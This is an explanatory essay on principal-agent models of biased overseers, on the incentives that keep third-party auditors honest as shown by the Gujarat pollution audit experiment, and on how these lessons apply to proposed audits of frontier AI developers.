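| 1.5 | 1.125 | 0.375 | 0.42 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
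| 2 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Even when her decisions are reviewed, a zealot finds more harms than an ally does, because she values even a moderate rule more. At a weight of 2, she finds three times as many. Review does reduce the number she finds, since she has less reason to look for harms if she can't regulate them as strictly as she wants.

Bias and review therefore each make the other more valuable to the president. Review adds nothing to her payoff when the agency shares her weights, but it adds 0.08 when the agency's weight is 1.5 and 0.75 when it is 2. Moving the agency from 1.5 to 2 lowers her payoff by 0.42 without review and raises it by 0.25 with review. Bubb and Warren conclude that a president with a reviewer should appoint the most zealous agency head available. The standard view had been that appointments and central review were substitutes, with review making up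 for appointees who turned out not to be loyal enough.

The president does best with a reviewer who leans slightly toward the agency. If the agency's weight is 2, raising the reviewer's weight from 1 to about 1.22 makes each rule slightly too strict and lowers its value to the president from 0.50 to 0.48. But the agency then finds 1.70 harms instead of 1.50, and the president's payoff rises to 0.81. This works only if she can commit to not overriding the reviewer's decisions.

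These payoffs leave out the burden of the agency's effort, because it doesn't fall on the president in the model. A principal who counted it would want less bias, and only as a correction for officials who would otherwise care too little about a good rule. If the agency valued a good rule at only half of what the public gains from it, its ideal weight under a neutral reviewer would be 1.5. If it valued the rule at the public's whole gain, the ideal weight would be 1, and the principal would do best with an ally.

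Ian Turner's *Political Agency, Oversight, and Bias* (2019) finds that the principal gains from an agent and an overseer with opposite biases, but only where oversight already affects the agent's effort. In Bubb and Warren's model, by contrast, a hostile reviewer discourages the agency by weakening every rule it makes possible. A reviewer with a weight of 0.5 would cut the zealot's finds from 1.5 to about 0.88. But where effort improves the quality of a policy that the reviewer may reject, a hostile reviewer can force the agent to do better work. If the reviewer would approve everything or reject everything regardless of quality, the opposing biases would produce no extra effort.

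### When the agency hides what it finds

So far the reviewer has known how harmful each pollutant is, but in practice the agency often knows more. Bubb and Warren consider an agency that sometimes learns whether a pollutant is serious or mild. It can show the reviewer its evidence or withhold it, but it can't fake evidence. If the agency shows nothing, the reviewer can't tell whether it is hiding evidence or has none.

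Suppose half of all pollutants are mild, with a benefit of 0.5 for each unit of stringency, and half are serious, with a benefit of 1.5. A neutral reviewer sets a rule of 0.5 for a mild pollutant, 1.5 for a serious one, and 1 if nobody knows which it is. An agency with a weight of 2 wants a rule of 1 for a mild pollutant. If the agency reports that the pollutant is mild, the reviewer sets a rule of 0.5. If the agency says nothing and the reviewer believes that it doesn't know, the reviewer sets the rule of 1 that the agency wants.

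An agency with a weight of 1.5 wants a rule of 0.75, halfway between the rules it would get by disclosing and by hiding, so it gains nothing by hiding. A weight of 1.5 is the highest at which the reviewer can rely on full disclosure. In general, the limit is the reviewer's weight multiplied by (L + M)/(2L), where L is the benefit from controlling a mild pollutant and M is the average benefit.

Disclosure is easier to obtain when the difference between pollutants is larger. If the benefits were 1/3 and 5/3, an agency with a weight of 2 would want a rule of 0.67 for the mild pollutant. Disclosure would bring a rule of 1/3 and silence a rule of 1, which are equally far from what the agency wants, so 2 is the highest weight at which it would be willing to disclose. If the benefits were 0.8 and 1.2, that limit would fall to 1.125, and any agency with a higher weight would hide that a pollutant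 was mild.

Reviewers can learn to distrust silence. If an agency learns the truth half the time and always hides mild findings, two-thirds of the pollutants it is silent about will be mild. In the original example, the reviewer would therefore set a rule of 0.83 for all of them. That rule is too strict for the mild pollutants and slightly too lax for the ones the agency knows nothing about. Each find is then worth 0.54 to the president, compared with 0.56 under full disclosure.

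Even so, the president does better with the zealot in this example. An agency with a weight of 2 that hides mild findings gives her 0.88, while an agency with a weight of 1.5 that discloses everything gives her 0.63. Bubb and Warren find that she should tolerate hiding when the missing information makes little difference to the right rule. When it makes a large difference, she should appoint someone just moderate enough to disclose. (Their 2012 draft states this result without a finished proof.)

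The principal can appoint a more extreme overseer when information is harder to hide. Bubb and Warren cite public comment on proposed rules and mandatory cost-benefit analysis, which expose facts that an agency might prefer to leave out. They expect more moderate appointees in highly technical fields where few rival interest groups can supply the missing information.

### Jobs with two sides

Zeal increases effort only on the side that the overseer favours. Suppose the agency is also supposed to find old rules that are too strict. Each old rule has a stringency of 2, and a neutral reviewer would reset it to 1, a gain of 0.5 for the president. An agency that shares her weight also gains 0.5, so it looks for old rules as hard as it looks for new harms. An agency with a weight of 1.5 gains nothing from a reset and won't look for old rules. An agency with a weight of 2 loses from a reset, so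 it would prefer that the reviewer not find out about them.

If both jobs matter equally, moderate bias no longer helps. The president gets a total of 0.5 from an agency with any weight between 0.5 and 1.5, because the agency finds one fewer outdated rule for every extra harm it finds. She gets 0.75 from a zealot with a weight of 2, because it stops looking for outdated rules altogether. She also gets 0.75 from an agency with a weight of 0, which sees no benefit in regulation and looks only for rules to relax. If she could appoint both the zealot and this agency and give each the job it cares about, she would get 1.5.

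Bubb and Warren consider only a single agency and find that when loosening old rules is important enough, the president should choose a head who is keener on deregulation than she is. This could make policy less stable, because each president would appoint zealots who push the rules further than even she would like, and a successor from the other party would then do the same in the opposite direction. Review reduces the swings in the rules but encourages presidents to appoint more extreme agency heads.

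#### Two advocates or one investigator

In *Advocates* (1999), Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole explain why two advocates may uncover more evidence than one neutral investigator would. Their argument applies when an investigator's reward depends on the final decision and not directly on the evidence she finds.

Suppose a ministry will leave a factory's pollution permit unchanged unless the evidence favours tightening or relaxing it. Searching for evidence on either side costs 1 and succeeds half the time. The ministry promises a lone investigator a bonus if the permit changes. If she searches one side, the chance of a change is 50%. If she searches both, it is still 50%, because half the time she finds evidence for exactly one side, and otherwise she finds either nothing or evidence for both, which cancels out. The second search doesn't improve her chance of a bonus, so no bonus of this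 kind, however large, would persuade her to make it.

Now suppose the ministry promises two advocates a bonus of 4 each, one if it tightens the permit and the other if it relaxes the permit. Each wins only when she finds evidence and her opponent does not, which happens 25% of the time if both search. Her expected bonus is therefore 1, just enough to cover the cost of her search. The ministry gets both searches for an expected payment of 2.

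The ministry could get the same result from one investigator by paying 2 for each piece of evidence, but only if it could tell good evidence from bad. Advocates are more useful to a principal who can reward people only for the outcome. But they also have reason to hide anything that helps the other side, so the principal depends on each opponent having the skill and money to find it.

### A slight bias can make ignorance cheaper to punish

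*Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2024) finds that a slightly biased delegate can be better than an unbiased one even if the bias doesn't make the delegate any keener to investigate. Take the ministry that wants a water company to spend the right amount on its pipes, which could be anything from 0 to 1. This time, the regulator has to investigate to learn the right amount, and may fail. An unbiased regulator that learned nothing would choose 0.5. The ministry can give the regulator more reason to investigate by forbidding amounts around 0.5, but then the ministry also suffers when the regulator learns nothing.

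Suppose the ministry forbids everything between 0.4 and 0.6. An unbiased regulator that learns nothing chooses 0.4, which adds 0.01 to both its own loss and the ministry's. A regulator with a bias of 0.04 would prefer 0.54, so the ministry can forbid everything between 0.44 and 0.64 instead. If this regulator learns nothing and chooses 0.44, it still adds 0.01 to its own loss, so its incentive to investigate is unchanged. But 0.44 is closer to what the ministry wants, so it adds only 0.0036 to the ministry's loss.

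When the investigation succeeds, the bias adds 0.0016 to the ministry's average loss. The ministry is still better off overall if the investigation fails more than one time in five.

The ministry must be able to ban the middle amounts in advance and keep to the ban. Ball and Gao also assume that an investigation reveals either everything or nothing, that losses grow with the square of the error, and that high and low cases are equally likely. Information must be hard enough to obtain that an investigation has a real chance of failing, but not so hard that a ban would do little to encourage effort. In their main example, the proof covers cases in which an unbiased regulator with no restrictions would learn the truth at least 63% of the time.

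The benefits are small. The best bias in that example is never more than about 0.045. Near its peak, the gain is about 0.0007, less than 1% of the ministry's loss from deciding alone. This is a reason not to reject a good candidate for a slight bias, but the gain is too small to be much of a reason to look for a biased candidate.

Ball and Gao also cite a 2009 model by Che and Kartik, in which an adviser gathers more information when her beliefs differ from the principal's. Suppose a minister thinks a product has an even chance of being dangerous, and an adviser is 90% sure that it is. The adviser expects a decisive test to persuade the minister nine times out of ten, so she has a strong reason to order one. She may therefore work harder even if she and the minister agree on how bad it would be to treat a safe product as dangerous or a dangerous one as safe.

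### Delegating to opponents

*Delegating to Enemies* (Gersen and Vermeule, 2012) makes a broader case for appointing people who disagree with the principal. Under its "enemy principle", a principal sometimes does best to delegate to an agent whose preferences differ from its own or are uncertain at the time. Such uncertainty is common in government, since a legislature that gives powers to a presidency can't know who will hold the office after the next election. Gersen and Vermeule accept that the ally principle holds in many cases, and want a general theory of delegation that includes both principles.

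One of Gersen and Vermeule's examples is the law clerks who help US Supreme Court justices draft opinions. Some justices hire only clerks who share their ideology. Others think a hard-working opponent can be more useful than an ally who works slightly less hard, according to a Wall Street Journal article excerpted in Harvard Law School's *Gersen and Vermeule on delegating to enemies in Columbia Law Review*. The article includes a hypothetical liberal clerk who drafts a conservative justice's attack on a healthcare law without believing her own arguments.

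The clerk example supports a weaker claim than Bubb and Warren's. This clerk gets the job because she works harder, not because she disagrees, much as a principal might prefer a strict but accurate licensing board to a loyal one that misreads files. The newspaper also speculates that a clerk might work harder to prove herself because she knows her legal views are suspect. That would make disagreement useful in itself, but Gersen and Vermeule do not make this argument.

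Justices are also unusually well placed to employ opponents, because they vote on the case themselves, read the draft, and have the expertise to notice a deliberately weak argument. A minister who relies on a hostile expert for facts that nobody else can check has none of these protections. The minister's position is closer to that of a reviewer whose agency hides its findings.

The models in this field suggest that, to get more effort, the principal needs an opponent who cares more about the particular task than the principal does, and that either the principal or a like-minded reviewer should control the final decision. A conservative central banker is an exception, because the government gains by giving up that control.

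### Evidence from the Nixon administration

Bubb and Warren illustrate their theory with the revival of the FTC and the creation of the EPA. By 1969 many observers considered the FTC moribund, and President Nixon called for more energetic investigations. He appointed Caspar Weinberger as chairman, and Weinberger removed 18 of the 31 most senior staff in about six months. Weinberger's successor replaced about a third of the less senior staff with people strongly committed to consumer protection. With the White House's consent, he also gave two senior posts to activist Democrats. Enforcement increased sharply. At the next chairman's confirmation hearing in 1973, a Republican senator said he hoped the nominee would become "a real zealot in terms of consumer affairs".

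Bubb and Warren use the FTC as their example of full delegation because, as an independent agency, it was free of White House review. In 1977 President Carter appointed an even more committed chairman, Michael Pertschuk. Under him, the FTC proposed restricting television advertising aimed at children, and the backlash eventually led Congress to curb the agency.

Nixon treated the EPA differently. He made it a single-mission agency in 1970, partly because his advisers feared that in a larger department, natural resource developers would drown out environmentalists. Its first head, William Ruckelshaus, enforced pollution laws aggressively. In 1971 the White House budget office told him to clear the EPA's rules with the office and other agencies, then blocked publication of air quality guidelines. Under the final version, states had more flexibility and were to consider the economic impact.

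Both cases fit the theory, but neither tests it, and Bubb and Warren say that testing it was not their goal. The FTC had been a source of patronage jobs for members of Congress, so replacing its staff might have increased effort even if the newcomers had no strong views. The Clean Air Act of 1970 gave the EPA short deadlines and prohibited it from considering costs when setting rules, so a moderate head might also have produced strict rules quickly.

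Ruckelshaus's appointment is also an awkward example because the model assumes that the president can see how zealous a candidate is, and Ruckelshaus was largely unknown to both industry and environmentalists when Nixon chose him. Nixon may have wanted a zealot, or Ruckelshaus's zeal may have surprised him. After the 1972 election, Ruckelshaus agreed to stay only if Nixon confirmed that the EPA had the final say over its rules. Nixon did so, although the budget office kept pressing for changes. The model also assumes that zealots will accept jobs in which someone else can weaken their rules, but this episode suggests that some may not.

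A better test would compare the number of new harms that agencies identify under zealous and moderate heads, with and without review. Researchers could also check Bubb and Warren's prediction that presidents choose more extreme officials for agencies under OIRA review than for independent ones.

### Zeal for the task and distance from the principal

Disagreement can make overseers work harder, but the procurement officers studied by Spenkuch and colleagues did worse work under presidents from the other party. This is probably because an overseer can diverge from the principal by valuing the results of its work either more or less than the principal does. Agencies with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 are equally far from a president whose weight is 1, but under a neutral reviewer the first finds one harm a year and the second finds none. A procurement officer who has lost interest in the government's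 programmes resembles the second agency.

An overseer who cares deeply about the task may still give up if she expects the principal to ignore what she finds. When the reviewer's weight on benefits is 0.2, even an agency with a weight of 2 finds only 0.38 harms a year. An environmentalist working for a president who wants few new rules could therefore put in little effort while still caring as much about pollution as before.

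The procurement data cannot distinguish between these explanations. When making an appointment, however, a principal can look for evidence that a candidate pursued similar problems when there was little reward for doing so, and can ask which findings she would expect the principal to act on. An opponent who has long exposed contract fraud may therefore be a better inspector than a loyal supporter with no interest in it, provided the opponent believes her reports will lead to action.

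## Appointing and paying auditors so that they report truthfully

An inspector who cares about contract fraud and finds plenty of it may still leave it out of her report if she is offered more money to stay silent. Replacing her may not help, because the next inspector will get the same offers. Staying silent is a goal induced by those offers, so the principal has to change the terms of the job.

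### The price of an honest report

In Tirole's model, the agent can secretly pay the supervisor to hide what she has seen. Suppose a factory has failed a pollution test and would pay its auditor up to 100 for a false pass. Some of the payment's value is lost in keeping it secret, because the factory may need a fake invoice or may have to offer a favour that is worth less to the auditor than it costs to provide. If half is lost, the auditor gains at most 50, so the principal can prevent the deal by making a truthful adverse report worth at least 50 more to her than a false pass.

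In general, if a false pass is worth V to the factory and a share k of any payment reaches the auditor, the reward for honesty must be at least kV. The principal pays it only when the auditor finds a violation. If one factory in five is in violation, the reward costs an average of 10 per audit.

Harsher penalties for pollution make a pass more valuable, so the auditor needs a larger reward for reporting truthfully. If a larger fine doubles V to 200, the reward has to double as well. The reward must also be larger when the factory can easily conceal what it gives the auditor in return for a pass. A factory that chooses its own auditor can offer her next year's contract, which it has no need to hide. Since it has to hire someone anyway, this adds nothing to its costs.

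Back-checks, in which someone independent repeats the auditor's measurement to test her report, lower the price. The table assumes that the factory pays in advance, that half of the payment reaches the auditor, and that a back-check always exposes a false pass.

| Arrangement | Most the factory would pay | Amount that reaches the auditor | Her expected loss from lying | Reward needed for honesty |
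|---|---|---|---|---|
| No back-checks | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Back-checks on one audit in five | 80 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| The same, and an exposed auditor loses future work worth 100 to her | 80 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| The same, and the factory pays a fine of 100 for an exposed false pass | 60 | 30 | 20 | 10 |

Without the fine, the principal would not need to offer any reward if one audit in three were back-checked. But dismissal deters an auditor only if the job is worth keeping. If her future work were worth 10 to her instead of 100, her expected loss in the third row would be 2, and the principal would have to offer a reward of 38.

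If the principal rewards adverse reports, an auditor who can invent violations will gain by inventing them, or by threatening to do so until clean factories pay her. Rewarding accuracy is safer, but the principal then needs a way to measure it.

### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of such reforms in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent the results to the plant and the state's Pollution Control Board.

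Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for filing inaccurate reports. Despite these safeguards, the Board thought the reports unreliable and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000, so auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

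The experiment covered all 473 plants that qualified for these audits in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 continued as before. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers chose an auditor for each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the average cost of the work and leave a small margin.
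3. Staff from independent engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the readings, typically within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the rate, but the visits were unannounced.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter received 40,000, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

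Pollution varies from day to day, so one mismatch between an audit and a back-check proves little. The researchers therefore scored each auditor on the average difference across nine pollutants, counting readings above the back-check as positive and readings below it as negative. An honest auditor's random errors would tend to cancel out, whereas regular under-reporting would pull the average below zero.

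Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to a sample of plants in the old system, whose auditors did not know this might happen. In the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these audits reported readings just below the limit, presumably because those looked more believable than very low ones. In the new system, such false reports were 23 percentage points less common, a fall of about 80%.

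Some of the 29% may not have been lies, because plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their cleaning equipment that day, whereas the back-checks were unannounced. But plants in both systems had advance notice of audits, so this can't easily explain the difference between the two systems.

The new system does not seem to have simply attracted more honest people, either. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both systems at once, and the results held when the researchers compared the same firm's reports in each. This is unusually clear evidence of an induced goal, because each firm had the same skills and principles in both systems.

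The plants also became cleaner. A survey about six months after the last audits found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report because the Board reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. If the Board had ignored violations, more truthful audits would probably have done little to reduce pollution.

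### What the experiment cannot separate

Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so the random assignment of plants can't show how much each part contributed. The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it started a year later. Duflo and colleagues offer evidence that the bonus improved reporting on its own, but that evidence doesn't come from the random comparison. Auditors may also have become more careful in the second year because they had seen how the back-checks worked.

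A higher fee alone would probably not have made auditors report truthfully. They received about 21,000 rupees more per plant than under the old system, but the researchers estimated that doing the work properly cost an extra 26,000. Without checks, an auditor could have kept the larger fee and made up the readings as before.

The researchers argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor who needs plants to rehire her will still value a reputation for leniency, even if she expects an occasional back-check. A well-paid auditor whom nobody checks can take a bribe as well as her fee. And if the fixed fee is below the cost of an audit, a randomly assigned auditor will be independent but unable to afford to do the work. This reasoning is convincing, but the experiment did not test it.

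The same researchers also tried increasing the number of government inspections. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report for the project's funder, describes how they hired recently retired Board staff to raise inspections from about two to about four per plant each year. The Board cited these plants for more violations, but in a preliminary analysis their pollution fell by an estimated 0.1 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The researchers suspect that too many steps still separated an inspection from a sanction. The estimate is too imprecise to establish that honest audits work better than extra inspections.

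The reforms had no clear effect on how many plants avoided audits altogether. In 2010, 30% of plants in the new system and 36% in the old one filed no report, a difference that could be due to chance. Some had closed or disputed that the rules applied to them, but others risked a penalty.

The gains also might not last. The survey of emissions took place in 2011, and auditors knew that the experiment would run for only two years. A permanent scheme would give them more to lose from dismissal, but it would also give plants and auditors more time to find ways around it. Duflo and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to other industries or countries. In 2013 they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors, so the Gujarat package is a strong candidate for a trial elsewhere.

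### Auditors of AI developers

Governments and companies are now designing audits of developers of the most capable AI models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, requires an annual independent audit of any developer that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and trains models with over 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the Act otherwise resembles laws in California and New York, neither of which requires such an audit.

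California's governor signed two bills on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. Under SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), a state agency will designate qualified auditors as "independent verification organizations", but developers don't have to hire one. AB 1405 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) creates a public register of auditors and bans unregistered auditors from assessing whether a company's AI controls comply with state law.

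On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments, including one to use an external auditor or evaluator.

The table compares these arrangements with the two systems in Gujarat.

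| Arrangement | Who appoints the auditor? | Who pays? | Who checks the report? | What does the auditor assess? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The Board, mostly as a formality | Pollution and how the plant controls it |
| Gujarat, new system | Researchers, at random | A central pool | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | The same, with a bonus for accuracy in the second year |
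| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | The public and state officials can read a redacted copy | Compliance with the Act's rules on safety frameworks |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Whoever wants the audit | The audited company may pay | A state agency may investigate complaints | Risks from AI systems, and controls needed to comply with state law |
| White House accord | The developer | Not specified | A committee of the developer's board receives it | Whether the developer's controls work as intended |

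The Illinois audits begin in 2028 and California's registration rule takes effect in 2029, so nobody can yet measure how truthful the reports will be. But the rules show which incentives auditors will still have to misreport.

#### Appointment and pay

Illinois prohibits a developer from making an auditor's pay depend on her findings, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. But the developer still chooses the auditor, and the audit rules do not stop it from replacing a critical one the following year. Suppose an auditor earns a profit of 10 a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for another five years if they stay on good terms. An adverse report puts 50 in profit at risk, even though her fees do not depend on her findings.

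SB 813 similarly lets auditors accept "reasonable market rates" from the companies they assess, as long as the amount doesn't depend on the result. But market rates can be too low to pay for a proper audit, as they were in Gujarat.

An auditor may also hope for a job with the company she audits. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars an individual from seeking or accepting one only while she is taking part in the audit, so the developer can hire her as soon as she finishes.

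California also reduced the value of a favourable verdict. An earlier version of the bill, included in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless shown otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. In Tirole's model, this lowers V and so makes it cheaper to keep auditors honest, but it also gives developers less reason to volunteer for an audit.

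#### Checking the report

None of these arrangements requires anyone to repeat a sample of the auditor's work. Illinois relies mainly on disclosure. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer may redact only for specified reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or public safety, and must explain the redactions as far as those reasons allow. The report has to describe the auditor's methods and how she handles conflicts of interest, which should help outsiders spot a careless audit. They will find it much harder to spot a dishonest one, because the developer makes the redactions and they can't see the underlying records.

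California relies more on complaints. Anyone may report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency can investigate and remove the auditor from the register. But a false pass benefits both the auditor and the developer, so often only an employee will both know about it and have a reason to report it. AB 1405 sensibly bans auditors from retaliating against employees who do. But the power to remove auditors may achieve little without back-checks. Gujarat could also decertify dishonest auditors, yet 29% of audits under its old system falsely reported compliance.

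Under the accord, auditors' reports go to an independent committee of each company's board. This is better than sending them only to the managers whose controls the auditor has tested. It would be better still if the committee also hired and dismissed the auditor, but the accord does not require this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government appoints no auditor and that there is no single testing method. The companies will meet to set standards themselves.

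#### What the auditor has to assess

In Illinois, the auditor assesses whether the developer has written, published and followed a safety framework that covers certain topics. The developer decides much of what the framework contains, including the thresholds at which it considers a model's capabilities dangerous, so an auditor could truthfully pass a developer that fully follows a weak framework. The accord has a similar limitation. As quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), it has the auditor assess whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. SB 813 comes closer to the public's concerns because its auditors must be able to assess the risks that a system poses.

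None of the arrangements specifies how an auditor should weigh a missed danger against a false alarm. In Illinois, the auditor has to judge whether the developer has "substantially complied", and two honest auditors with different thresholds for compliance could reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence. A developer that can choose between them can get a favorable verdict by hiring the more lenient one, without corrupting either.

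#### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An evaluator who works inside a company can watch training and internal testing as they happen, so the company would find it harder to hide problems from her than from someone who visits once a year.

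She may also find it harder to stay impartial. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors can't remain impartial when deeply involved in their clients' interests. The Gujarat results suggest that better incentives can partly overcome this problem, but those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant. An embedded evaluator depends on the company every day for access and cooperation. The pledges will therefore be worth much more if an outside body selects, pays and regularly rotates the evaluators, and if the company can't remove one without that body's consent.

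### The case for letting developers pay

There are good arguments for letting developers fund and even choose their auditors. An auditor needs to see unreleased models and confidential records, and a developer will probably share more with a firm it trusts than with one the state imposed on it. Illinois entitles auditors to all the materials they reasonably need, but it also lets developers restrict note-taking and copying and require auditors to read documents on the developer's premises. An unwilling developer could use these rules to slow an audit.

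Few people know how to test the most capable models, and many of these people have worked for developers. A strict ban on past ties to developers would exclude some of the best candidates, and a government agency might struggle to match developers' pay. A developer can also hire an auditor quickly, while a public body may need a new budget and a competitive tender. If models change every few months, the developer may have replaced a model by the time a slow audit of it is finished.

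These are strong reasons for using developers' money and seeking their cooperation, but weaker reasons for letting developers choose their auditors. A levy on developers could fund a central pool that pays for audits, and an independent body could assign auditors from a list of firms it has already checked for expertise and security. In both years of the Gujarat experiment, more auditors volunteered than the new system needed. However, the researchers raised the money for Gujarat's central pool, so the experiment did not test whether a levy on the plants would have worked.

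Random assignment will also be harder with AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, whereas only a few may be able to audit a leading AI developer. A random choice could give a biosecurity assessment to a firm that specialises in cyberattacks. The independent body could limit the choice to firms qualified for the job and let the developer reject one of them. This would protect the developer from an unsuitable auditor without letting it pick the most lenient one.

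Back-checks would need adapting too, because a model may change between tests and much of an audit is a matter of judgement, whereas two teams can measure the same chimney ten days apart with the same equipment. The developer would have to preserve the version that the auditor tested, along with its records, so that a second team could rerun a random sample of the tests. Duflo and colleagues also cite a theoretical proposal by Rahman, in which the principal secretly changes something and sees whether the agent reports it. An AI regulator could insert a fictitious safety violation into the records that an auditor receives. This would show whether she had examined them, but only if the developer helped to plant the violation and didn't warn her.

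### The order in which to fix the terms

Reform should start with how auditors are appointed. As long as the overseen party can choose and replace its auditor, the auditor's wish to be rehired will work against every other reform. A public body should assign auditors, at random where enough candidates are qualified, and decide whether to renew their contracts. Before anyone knows who will get the job, the principal should also define what the auditor has to assess and how to weigh false alarms against missed problems.

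The principal should make its own estimate of what a proper audit costs and use a central pool to pay the auditor a flat fee somewhat above that, so that she has something to lose. She should not earn more for adverse findings unless the evidence would be very hard to fake.

Back-checks should begin with the first reports but affect pay only later. In Gujarat, the first year's results let the researchers show each auditor how the accuracy score worked before it affected her income. A principal can also use that year to learn how much honest measurements normally differ. The rate of back-checks can be public as long as the dates are secret. If 20% of reports are back-checked, an auditor who falsifies ten has an 89% chance of having at least one of them checked.

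Dismissal should come last, because dismissing an auditor fairly requires evidence from back-checks. Without it, the principal would have to rely largely on complaints, and the firms with the most to hide have the most reason to complain about a strict auditor. An auditor should lose her job for repeated errors in the same direction, not for a single mismatch with a back-check. Where the law already lets developers appoint their own auditors, as in Illinois, the state could start by requiring developers to get its consent before replacing an auditor who has filed an adverse report.
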